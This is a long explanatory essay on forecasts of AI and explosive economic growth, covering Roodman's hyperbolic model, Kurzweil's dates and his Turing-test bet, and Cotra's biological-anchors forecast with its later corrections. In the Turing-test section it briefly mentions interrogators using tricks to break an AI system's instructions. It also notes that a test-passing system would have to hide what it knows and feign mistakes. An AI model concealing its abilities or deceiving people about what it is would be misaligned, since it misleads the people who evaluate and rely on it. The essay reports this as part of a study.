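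He also reported where the model fits badly. He compared actual output at each date with the range of outcomes simulated using only earlier data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above at least 90% of the simulations, and the four latest figures, all since 1990, were unusually low. If the model were right, the highs and lows would be scattered evenly through time. Growth is also slower than the model implies. Without shocks or the constant δ, a blow-up in 2047 requires growth of about 9% a year in 2026, and one in 2063 requires about 5%, but the world economy grows at about 3%.

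Roodman nevertheless thinks economists should take the acceleration seriously, because it follows from their own theory. Standard models produce steady growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate. He shows that growth accelerates if society invests part of its output in technology as well. Suppose labour, capital, skills, technology and output all start at 1. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Society then has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by 4 instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs raises output ninefold, to 36.

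The main evidence against this is that American output per person has grown at about 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman knows of no equally simple theory that explains this steadiness, but it is still evidence without one. He does not expect infinite output. When he included natural resources that growth uses up, his simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and could either surge or shrink.

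### Garfinkel's criticism of the ancient data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel (2020) questioned whether there was a long acceleration to explain. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seemed to be one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost nothing to show that this continued an older trend, and thought a single jump fitted the evidence at least as well. When he fitted a growth equation to population figures up to 1700, the exponent corresponding to Roodman's B came out between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, the value for ordinary exponential growth.

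Garfinkel also doubted Kremer's explanation. Taken to an extreme, the theory can imply that if hunter-gatherers were as numerous as people are today, they would soon innovate faster than modern societies do. It also leaves little separate role for the energy sources, institutions and organised research that historians emphasise. Roodman replied that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, and that these too may improve faster when more people experiment with them.

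Paul Christiano answered with a calculation. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced about a 13,000-fold increase over the previous ten thousand years. Kremer's table shows only about a fortyfold increase, from 4 million to 170 million, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, that slower rate would have produced about a hundredfold increase over the previous ten thousand years, which is hard to rule out with such poor data. Christiano provisionally accepted that the figures for these centuries are too noisy to show acceleration. He still preferred a continuous curve because it needs fewer assumptions than a series of jumps, and because growth did accelerate after 1500, where the data are better.

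Garfinkel's criticism therefore removes much of the support for a smooth hyperbola, and with it any reason to trust a date such as 2047. It does less damage to the general expectation of faster growth. Garfinkel conceded that if growth has jumped twice in human history, a forecaster with no other information should probably give better than even odds that it will jump again. But it is hard to estimate when that would happen from only two jumps in ten thousand years.

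### AI in place of the missing people

In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argues that the doomsday prediction failed because the loop from people to ideas to output and back to people broke. When population growth slowed, the economy could no longer turn wealth into more researchers. He adds that AI could restore this ability, because a company can spend money on computers that do research without waiting for anyone to be born and educated.

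Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, puts the argument in economic terms and defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year. Over the last 10,000 years, labour, capital and technology could all grow with output, and the demographic transition explains why growth did not keep accelerating in modern times. If AI can replace human labour, more output can again mean more workers. This would also explain how growth could accelerate after 150 steady years, which simply extending Roodman's curve cannot explain.

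*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sets the amount of AI labour equal to the available computing power multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses it, so research that raises efficiency also supplies more labour for research. Whether growth then becomes hyperbolic depends on the dividing line for algorithmic efficiency described earlier.

Ord adds that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the time for each round of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. The 1960 population forecast could never have met this condition, because each round includes children growing up, which takes nearly two decades. AI systems can be copied much faster, but any fixed minimum time per round would still rule out infinite growth, as in the earlier example of projects that wait for factories. How fast growth could get depends on how much research AI can do and how quickly that research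 leads to better AI, and population records from before computers contain no evidence on either point.

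## Kurzweil's dates: human-level AI in 2029, merger with machines by 2045

Ray Kurzweil worked from a century of data about computers, which the population records lack. He had built early machines for reading print aloud and recognising speech. He predicted human-level AI in 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and the singularity in 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

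His standard for 2029 has varied. In 2005 he tied it to the Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for human in conversation. But *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as expecting an AI by then that can "do everything that any human being can do", which would seem to include physical work such as surgery and plumbing.

### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that biological and technological evolution both build on their own results. Each stage supplies better methods for the next, so progress speeds up. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, which speeds up progress further.

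Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. The points curve upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would be a straight line. The doubling time fell from three years in 1910–1950 to two years in 1950–1966, and to about one year by 2001. He calls this double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

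Moore's law covers only the last part of the chart, which shows integrated circuits. The earlier parts show electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Each technology followed an S-curve, with a slow start, rapid growth and a levelling off, and each time engineers found a replacement. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over, but he was generalising from four earlier replacements, which don't guarantee a fifth.

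*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, derives the curve from two assumptions. Computing power per dollar is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power in use. With constant spending, the result is ordinary exponential growth. If spending also grows exponentially, growth becomes double exponential. The formula that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century data is

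log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11

Kurzweil also considered the hyperbolic law behind the 1960 population forecast, but rejected it because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential matched the trends. A double exponential has no mathematical singularity, so he had to choose a threshold to name a date.

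### How the calculation reaches 2045

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument from the book. With the brain estimate put first, it runs as follows:

1. A human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Ten billion brains, a generous figure for humanity, perform 10²⁶.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
3. The world will by then spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000. Each year's new computers will therefore perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all human brains together.
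4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶, so a year's new computers will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
5. The first of these events is not a profound enough change to count as the singularity, but the second is.

Step 5 is a judgement, and AI Impacts finds no explanation of why the events of the early 2030s would fall short or why a billion is the right multiple. A billion might mark the point by which something disruptive should surely have happened, but that would be an upper limit rather than a predicted date.

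The table below shows when Kurzweil's own formula reaches other multiples, if spending stays at a trillion dollars a year.

| New computing capacity each year, as a multiple of all human brains | Calculations per second that $1,000 must buy | Year by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁷ | 2026 |
| 1,000 | 10²⁰ | 2034 |
| 1 million | 10²³ | 2042 |
| 1 billion | 10²⁶ | 2049 |
| 1 trillion | 10²⁹ | 2055 |

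The formula gives 2049 for the billionfold multiple, four years later than the date in the main text of the same book. Someone who considered matching all human brains disruptive enough would have predicted 2026, while someone who required a trillionfold multiple would have predicted 2055. In Kurzweil's defense, a thousandfold change in the multiple moves the date by only six to eight years.

The same is true of the brain estimate, the starting point for Ajeya Cotra's later forecast. The 10¹⁶ figure is for reproducing what each brain region does. The appendix gives about 10¹⁹ for simulating every neuron and connection, which would move the billionfold date from 2049 to 2055.

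The growth law matters far more. Under the formula, the roughly 30 doublings from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ take 23 years because each doubling is faster than the last. The billionfold date would instead be 2056 if computing power per dollar doubled every year from 2026, or 2086 if it doubled every two years.

Computing prices have fallen more slowly than the formula predicted. It predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023. Nvidia's leading AI chip that year, the H100, performed about 10¹⁵ at the precision commonly used for training and cost roughly $25,000 to $30,000. At that price, $1,000 bought a few times 10¹³ calculations per second, which the formula predicted for about 2015. The gap is smaller for consumer chips and less precise arithmetic, but it remains.

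### Merging with machines

Kurzweil does not expect AI to replace humanity. He expects people to absorb it, and says that the intelligence that emerges will still represent human civilisation. His 2005 book gives a timetable:

- **2020s:** robots the size of blood cells, called nanobots, scan the brain from inside, and researchers build working models of it
- **2029:** a computer passes the Turing test
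- **2030s:** nanobots and other implants extend people's minds, and non-biological thinking gradually comes to outweigh the biological kind
- **around 2040:** the technology exists to copy a particular person's mind into a computer
- **2045:** the singularity.

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil again predicts that nanobots will enter the brain through its capillaries in the 2030s and connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud. He expects this to expand human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his earlier prediction that people would multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by the same year. He may not have been measuring quite the same thing each time, but the multiple shrank by a factor of a thousand and the date did not change. On his own curve, a change of that size should have moved the date by about seven years.

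Brain implants in 2026 are far more modest. In clinical trials, people with paralysis use them to move a cursor, type, and in some cases speak through a synthesised voice. Surgeons place the electrodes in or on the brain. The best-known implant, Neuralink's, has about a thousand electrodes, or one for every hundred million neurons on Kurzweil's count of 100 billion. These devices mainly carry signals out of the brain, while an extension of the neocortex would also have to send rich signals back in. Existing implants that send signals in, such as those for deafness, restore a lost sense but don't change reasoning.

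The prediction for the 2030s could still come true, but the step before it is far behind schedule. Nobody is close to scanning a living human brain with nanobots, and the neuroscientist David Linden has argued that the spaces between brain cells are too small for nanobots to move through. If human-level AI arrives in 2029 and the connection to the brain comes decades later, the most capable intelligence will be separate from people in the meantime. Kurzweil's reassurance that it will still be "ours" depends on that gap being short.

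### The same predictions, counted twice

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil made 147 predictions for 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", or 86% in total. He called 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, asked volunteers to grade the same book. He divided the text into 172 statements, which nine people marked on a five-point scale from true to false. Their marks were 42% "true" or "weakly true" and 46% "false" or "weakly false". A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, was harsher, with 30% true and 57% false.

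Much of the difference comes from how literally each side read the text. Kurzweil had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore small music players as pins. A reader in 1999 would probably have imagined something more dramatic. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted cameras and music players as computers. He had written that certain displays would exist, and he considered a few military and specialist products enough to confirm this. He also allowed some leeway on timing, since the book made its predictions by decade.

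The two sides also divided the text into predictions differently. Commenters on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted that if three statements depend on a fourth that turns out false, a grader who separates them records four failures where Kurzweil might record one. Splitting can also help him. He predicted that long-distance traffic would use "intelligent roads" while local roads stayed mostly conventional. He scored one out of two because the easy half was true, although the ambitious half, which mattered more, was false.

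Neither percentage shows whether his method works, because nobody knows how well another informed person would have done in 1999. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* argues that his clearest successes were vague or described things already under way. Armstrong, however, thought even 30% was much better than chance for predictions this specific, and judged Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

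The predictions for 2019, from the same book, did worse. Armstrong divided them into 105 statements, which 34 volunteers graded. The volunteers marked 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* All of them rejected five statements, each about virtual reality or three-dimensional calls convincing enough to replace physical presence. They gave their highest marks to predictions that an underclass would persist and that privacy would remain a major political issue.

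One commenter observed that Kurzweil tended to overestimate change in hardware and biology but predicted software much more accurately. In 1999 he expected neural networks to be in wide use by 2019, along with everyday speech recognition and translation, which few would have inferred from the methods of the time. If this pattern holds, it makes the 2029 date more plausible and the merger less so, because the merger needs new hardware inside the body.

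### The bet on 2029

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the loser's money goes to a charity that the winner chooses. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. A committee with one member from each side and a third whom those two choose appoints three judges and three human "foils", people who compete with the computer to seem human. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of conversation in a trial. Candidates may invent life histories. The computer then has to pass two tests:

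- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three foils.

The second rule is stricter than it looks, because even if the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would pass it only somewhat more than half the time.

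Kurzweil has not prematurely claimed that his prediction came true. When promoters announced in 2014 that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, he published a transcript to show how poorly it performed, and he expected a long period of dubious claims.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) provides much stronger evidence. The researchers recruited 284 people for an experiment in which interrogators chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose which was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to act as an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, interrogators chose it over the real person in 73% of its games. Without that persona, they chose it in only 36%. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%, which shows that they were not merely guessing.

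The bet would allow such a persona, since candidates may invent their histories. Its longer interviews and more expert judges would be harder for an AI to overcome. A typical game ended after eight messages, and interrogators made small talk in 61% of games. Interrogators who made strange remarks, or tried known tricks for breaking an AI system's instructions, were right most often. Judges whom Kapor helps to choose would surely use such methods, and they would have two hours to do so.

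Other experiments suggest that time may matter, but they don't settle how much. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit and tested an older model, GPT-4. Only one participant mistook it for a person, and participants needed more than five minutes to decide. The version of Jones and Bergen's study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 adds an experiment. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, some conversations in it lasted up to 15 minutes, an eighth of the length in the bet.

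Speech is harder for machines to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best system to be human 37.8% of the time in English, compared with 86.7% for real speakers. This result gives little support to Kapor's side of the bet, because the bet uses only text and the AI systems tested were already at least a generation old.

In October 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning his bet (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*; Barnett, 2020). That seems reasonable, given three years of further progress and companies with ample resources to train a system for the test. But a system trained to pass for human has to hide what it knows and make plausible mistakes, so a win would confirm Kurzweil's date for the Turing test without showing that AI can do everything people can.

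### Milestones and the end of the curve

Kurzweil supports his law with history as well as computer prices. In a Scientific American article, he wrote that the time between important events was getting shorter, and his 2005 book plots such events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled similar data, became a critic of how Kurzweil used such data.

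The acceleration may partly reflect how the events were chosen, because people remember the recent past in more detail. Suppose a historian lists one event from ten billion years ago, one from a billion, one from a hundred million, and so on. The gaps shrink by a factor of ten each time and approach zero in the year the historian is writing. A list compiled the same way in 1900 would have converged on 1900. Kurzweil answered that he had used fifteen lists from different sources and found the same acceleration in all of them. But the compilers could all share the same bias, so their agreement is weak support. The data on computers do not have this problem, and a forecast based on them alone would be almost as well supported.

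Modis also argued that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever. Growth usually follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first. He calculated that if technology does the same, a quantity at the apparent "knee" of its curve will grow only about a hundredfold more, far less than a billionfold.

Kurzweil accepts that single technologies follow S-curves but thinks that a chain of them can continue until computers approach physical limits. In 2001 he said these limits would not matter this century, but in 2010 he expected computers to reach them late in the century. Either timeline leaves room for a billionfold gain by 2045. However, distant limits show only that the chain could continue, and by 2023 computing already cost more than his curve predicted.

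### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized the forecast in 2011 for its assumptions about software. They argued that faster computers would not be enough without programs that think, and that writing such programs would require either a detailed understanding of the brain or an equally difficult invention from scratch. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow both approaches. By this they meant that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more special cases and new theories they need, so understanding slows down even as the instruments improve.

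Kurzweil had already called hardware necessary but not sufficient in his 2001 essay. He expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain's design, and pointed out that the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year. AI Impacts notes that he never used this progress to estimate when the software would be ready. Linden objected that Kurzweil confused collecting data with understanding it. The speed of reading genomes, for example, has also grown exponentially, while knowledge of how genes work has grown slowly.

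In reply to Allen and Greaves, Kurzweil argued that the brain must be simpler than it looks. After compression, the human genome holds only about 50 million bytes, and perhaps half of that describes the brain, so most of the brain's trillions of connections must come from repeated patterns. The genome's size does limit how much information the design can contain, but it is much weaker evidence of how hard the design is to work out, because a short set of instructions can produce results that nobody can predict by reading it.

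AI developed along a route that neither side had emphasised. Today's language models learn from enormous quantities of text, and their makers did not need a blueprint of the brain. Allen and Greaves were right to doubt that neuroscience would produce the software on Kurzweil's schedule, but the brake they described did not stop engineers from training systems that nobody fully understands. In 2001 Kurzweil had mentioned training large neural networks as an alternative. He also predicted that year that computers would begin to read and understand documents by themselves in the 2010s, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. His prediction was a few years early but otherwise a fair description of how companies build language models.

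### Dates within the forecaster's lifetime

Some critics suspect that Kurzweil's dates reflect his hopes. In 1993 Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked at colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and found that the predicted dates fell close to each person's seventieth birthday. The Maes–Garreau law, named after her and the journalist Joel Garreau, holds more generally that people tend to place hopeful predictions at the latest date they could still live to see.

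Kurzweil, born in 1948, turned 70 in 2018 and would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, so his dates don't fit Maes' original pattern. They fit the looser version if he lives unusually long, as he intends to. He has co-written two books on staying healthy and argues that delaying AI leads to more deaths. His personal stake is a reason to check his assumptions more carefully, but it doesn't make any of them false.

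Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the law in *How We're Predicting AI* and found little support for it. They had collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines, and they compared each date with the forecaster's life expectancy. The dates ranged from well before to well after the forecasters' expected deaths, without clustering around them. However, more than a third of the forecasters, whenever they wrote, placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future. Kurzweil published his prediction for 2029 in 1999, 30 years ahead, and has not changed it since.

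## Cotra's forecast from the computing power of the brain

Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to run a brain. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), where training means building up a model's abilities by adjusting it on data. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) then worked out when a developer could afford that much computation. Her technical advisers were Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic.

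She had in mind a single model that, running in many copies, would raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train.

### Six anchors for the training requirement

Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra took her estimates from biology, which has already produced human intelligence. She called them anchors.

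The smallest anchor is a human lifetime. Cotra estimated that the brain runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a tenth of Kurzweil's figure. A person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, so a lifetime of learning comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. She multiplied this by a thousand, partly because AI models need far more examples than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. She still doubted the result, because it implied that a company could probably have already trained a transformative model for $30 million to $1 billion. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and gave less probability to those between 10²³ and 10²⁷, which raised the median for this anchor to 10²⁸.

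The largest anchor is evolution. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a small worm's, performing 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, that makes 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave a 90% chance that this amount or less would be enough. Training AlphaStar, a 2019 system that plays the video game StarCraft, took less computation than evolution used in one second on these figures, yet AlphaStar can do much more than the first jellyfish-like animals could.

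Between these extremes are three anchors that start from a neural network about as powerful as a brain. Cotra assumed that it would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second. A network of that size would typically have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and larger networks need more data. The training cost is then

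training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

The middle term is the effective horizon length, or roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be months or years for learning a difficult new skill from scratch. With a horizon of 32 seconds and about 22 trillion data points, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³, or 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, close to Cotra's median for short horizons. She called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

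The genome anchor keeps the brain's computing power but allows only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome, and assumes horizons of years. Cotra was sceptical of it because a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. By the same reasoning, researchers should have been able to spend two or three million dollars to train a model that learns new video games as well as people do, but nobody had.

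| Anchor | Median training requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

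The weights are Cotra's own judgements. She treated the long-horizon network as a cautious default and gave an 80% chance that its requirement or a smaller one would be enough. For the last row, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

### When the computation becomes affordable

All these requirements apply to the methods of 2020. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by a research group that tracks AI trends, lists the three trends that Cotra used to turn them into dates:

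- Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold fall.
- Spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output.

After 2025, the three trends together multiply the effective computation in the largest training run by about 2.5 each year. The model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She thought the model gave too high a chance for early dates, because obstacles such as regulation could delay it, and too low a chance for late dates, because researchers would probably find other ways to build it by then.

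A simplified calculation that ignores the limits on the trends shows how much the date depends on each input. For example, if the starting point is 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and the requirement is 10³⁴, computation must increase by a factor of about 33 billion. With growth of 2.5 times a year, this takes 26 years, until around 2046. With growth of 15 times a year (5 from computation and 3 from algorithms), it takes nine years, until around 2029. The requirement matters less than the growth rate, especially when growth is fast. At 2.5 times a year, a requirement of 10³¹ gives 2039 and one of 10³⁸ gives 2056. At 15 times a year, the same requirements give 2026 and 2032, so a ten-million-fold difference in the requirement shifts the date by only six years.

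Cotra also published conservative and aggressive settings for her model. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was 2% with the conservative settings, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with the aggressive ones. In a forecasting tournament known as the XPT, superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) estimated some of the same inputs. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance by 2070 when it uses their estimates. But when asked directly, the median superforecaster said 3.75%.

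### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imagined conversations. It begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected in 1988 that machines would reach human-level intelligence by about 2010.

Yudkowsky mainly argued that knowing how much computation the brain uses does not help predict when people will discover how to build AI, because AI will run on whatever design people find, rather than the one evolution found. AI might need far less computation than the brain if its algorithm is better, or far more if its algorithm is clumsy. He agreed that AI will arrive eventually, but thought people almost never get the timing of an invention right until it is about two years away. For example, some people foresaw nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive in 1945.

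Cotra's own table partly supports this objection. Her lifetime and evolution anchors are both meant to measure the computation behind human intelligence, but they differ by a factor of ten trillion. Yudkowsky also thought 2050 was too late for a separate reason. If enlarging existing networks would produce transformative AI only in the 2050s, he thought researchers would probably discover a better method before then.

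Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism addressed assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. She had estimated when enlarging the networks of 2020 would become an affordable way to build transformative AI, without claiming that it would be built that way. A better method would only bring the date forward. Karnofsky therefore argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the forecast works best as a rough latest date. He found it useful even though he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard.

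Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence. He argued that if people do not know how to build AI, it could also take more computing power than estimated, so the date is not an upper limit either. Karnofsky's answer is still the better description of what the calculation can support. But a rough latest date should fall well after the forecaster's median, and Cotra said in 2022 that the model's results had been close to her overall view in 2020. She was therefore also using the model to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, not only to set a latest date.

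### The 2022 revision

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She gave a 15% chance that it would arrive by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from about 15% in her earlier forecast) and 60% by 2050.

Cotra's most important change was to lower the threshold for transformative AI. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, scientific research in particular. In 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then help build ones that automate the rest of science. She also decided that such systems would not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short training horizons more plausible. Neither change was based mainly on new measurements.

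Other changes did come from evidence. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* reports that deep learning had kept improving with scale and that some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected. A dollar in 2020 also bought nearly ten times as much computation as Cotra had estimated. In the illustration above, at a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, that correction alone brings the date forward by two and a half years. Research on a model called Chinchilla supported a later date. It showed that training data should grow in proportion to a network's size, which is faster than Cotra had assumed and makes a brain-sized network more expensive to train.

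Readers noticed that the probability in her new forecast rose by nearly four percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, but by only one point a year over the following decade. Cotra replied that spending on training could not keep growing at its current pace for long, so if the boom did not produce transformative AI, each later year would add less to the probability. One commenter accepted the reasoning but doubted that anyone could be confident the slowdown would come right around 2040.

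### How the inputs have fared

It is too early to judge Cotra's median of 2050, but the forecast's inputs can be checked. In 2025, John Crox checked the inputs to a later model by Tom Davidson, which added AI that speeds up its own development and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections of companies' plans. In February 2026, Scott Alexander applied Crox's results to Cotra's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

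Cotra forecast spending and chip prices well but left out a third source of growth, longer training runs. With that included, computation grows 3.6 times a year by Crox's figures. Her large error was assuming that algorithms became about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while the newer estimate is 3 times.

She had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a study of image-classification programs by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not optimise for it directly as they could for a benchmark. Astral Codex Ten explains that the measured speed of progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty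 of the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy and few improvements were left to find, while the most advanced models still had much room for improvement.

The table below applies each correction to the earlier illustration, with a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP.

| Assumption | Yearly gain from computation | Yearly gain from algorithms | Combined | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's trends after 2025 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2046 |
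| Algorithms improve at the AlexNet rate | 1.9 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 2041 |
| Algorithms corrected | 1.9 | 3 | 5.7 | 2034 |
| Computation corrected | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 2036 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 | 3 | 10.7 | 2030 |

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress moves the date most, by 12 years. About five of those years come from Cotra's choice of a rate below the AlexNet rate, and the other seven come from the difference between the AlexNet and frontier rates. Correcting the growth in computation moves the date by ten years, but this overstates her error because the first row leaves out the rapid rise in spending that she expected before 2025. Astral Codex Ten puts the total growth that she and Davidson expected at 3.6 times a year. With that rate, the illustration gives a date of 2039, and correcting only algorithmic progress changes it to about 2031.

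When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's full model, the model also gave 2030. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both calculations use the same growth rates and similar guesses about the training requirement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a December 2025 update from the AI Futures Project, notes that Davidson took his requirement from Cotra's method. A large error in the requirement would therefore make both dates wrong.

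The critics had mixed success. Astral Codex Ten finds that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has replaced deep learning, though his argument for a date before 2050 looks sound. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that the model mostly restated an assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, but his passing remark about the thin research on algorithms turned out to matter more. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out in 2022 that Cotra had used single values for uncertain trends where she should have used ranges. That made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters' current medians.

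The anchors are harder to assess. Roodman, who reviewed a draft in 2020, was most critical of its "ecumenical" mixture of anchors, but according to a retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, the model's estimates barely change if only the medium-horizon network is kept. The retrospective also treats the shortest horizons as ruled out, because METR finds that AI systems already complete tasks that take people hours and the world has not been transformed. However, METR measures the length of tasks that finished systems can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience each training example requires. Language models learn largely by predicting the next word, with a horizon of about a second, and they still manage such tasks. That supports the researchers who told Cotra that prediction might account for most of the computation used in training.

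The effective computation developers have already used is a better test. Growing 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's level, the effective computation in the largest training runs passed the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ FLOP in 2024 without an economic transformation, which counts against that anchor. At the same rate, it will reach the short-horizon requirement of 10³¹ FLOP in 2027.

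## The software feedback-loop model and its estimates

Cotra assumed that human researchers would keep improving algorithms at a steady pace. Tom Davidson's 2023 model dropped that assumption and let AI speed up its own development. Later work has concentrated on software because the feedback loop is faster there. A chip factory takes years to build, whereas a company can use a better AI system in its own research almost at once. Chan and colleagues therefore ask whether software alone could set off an intelligence explosion while the stock of chips stays roughly the same. Much of their answer depends on a short equation and on a number, r, that nobody has measured well.

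### From Jones's equation to r

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe how an economy's technology grows. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves.
- E is effective research labour, human or artificial.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, some of them duplicate one another's work.
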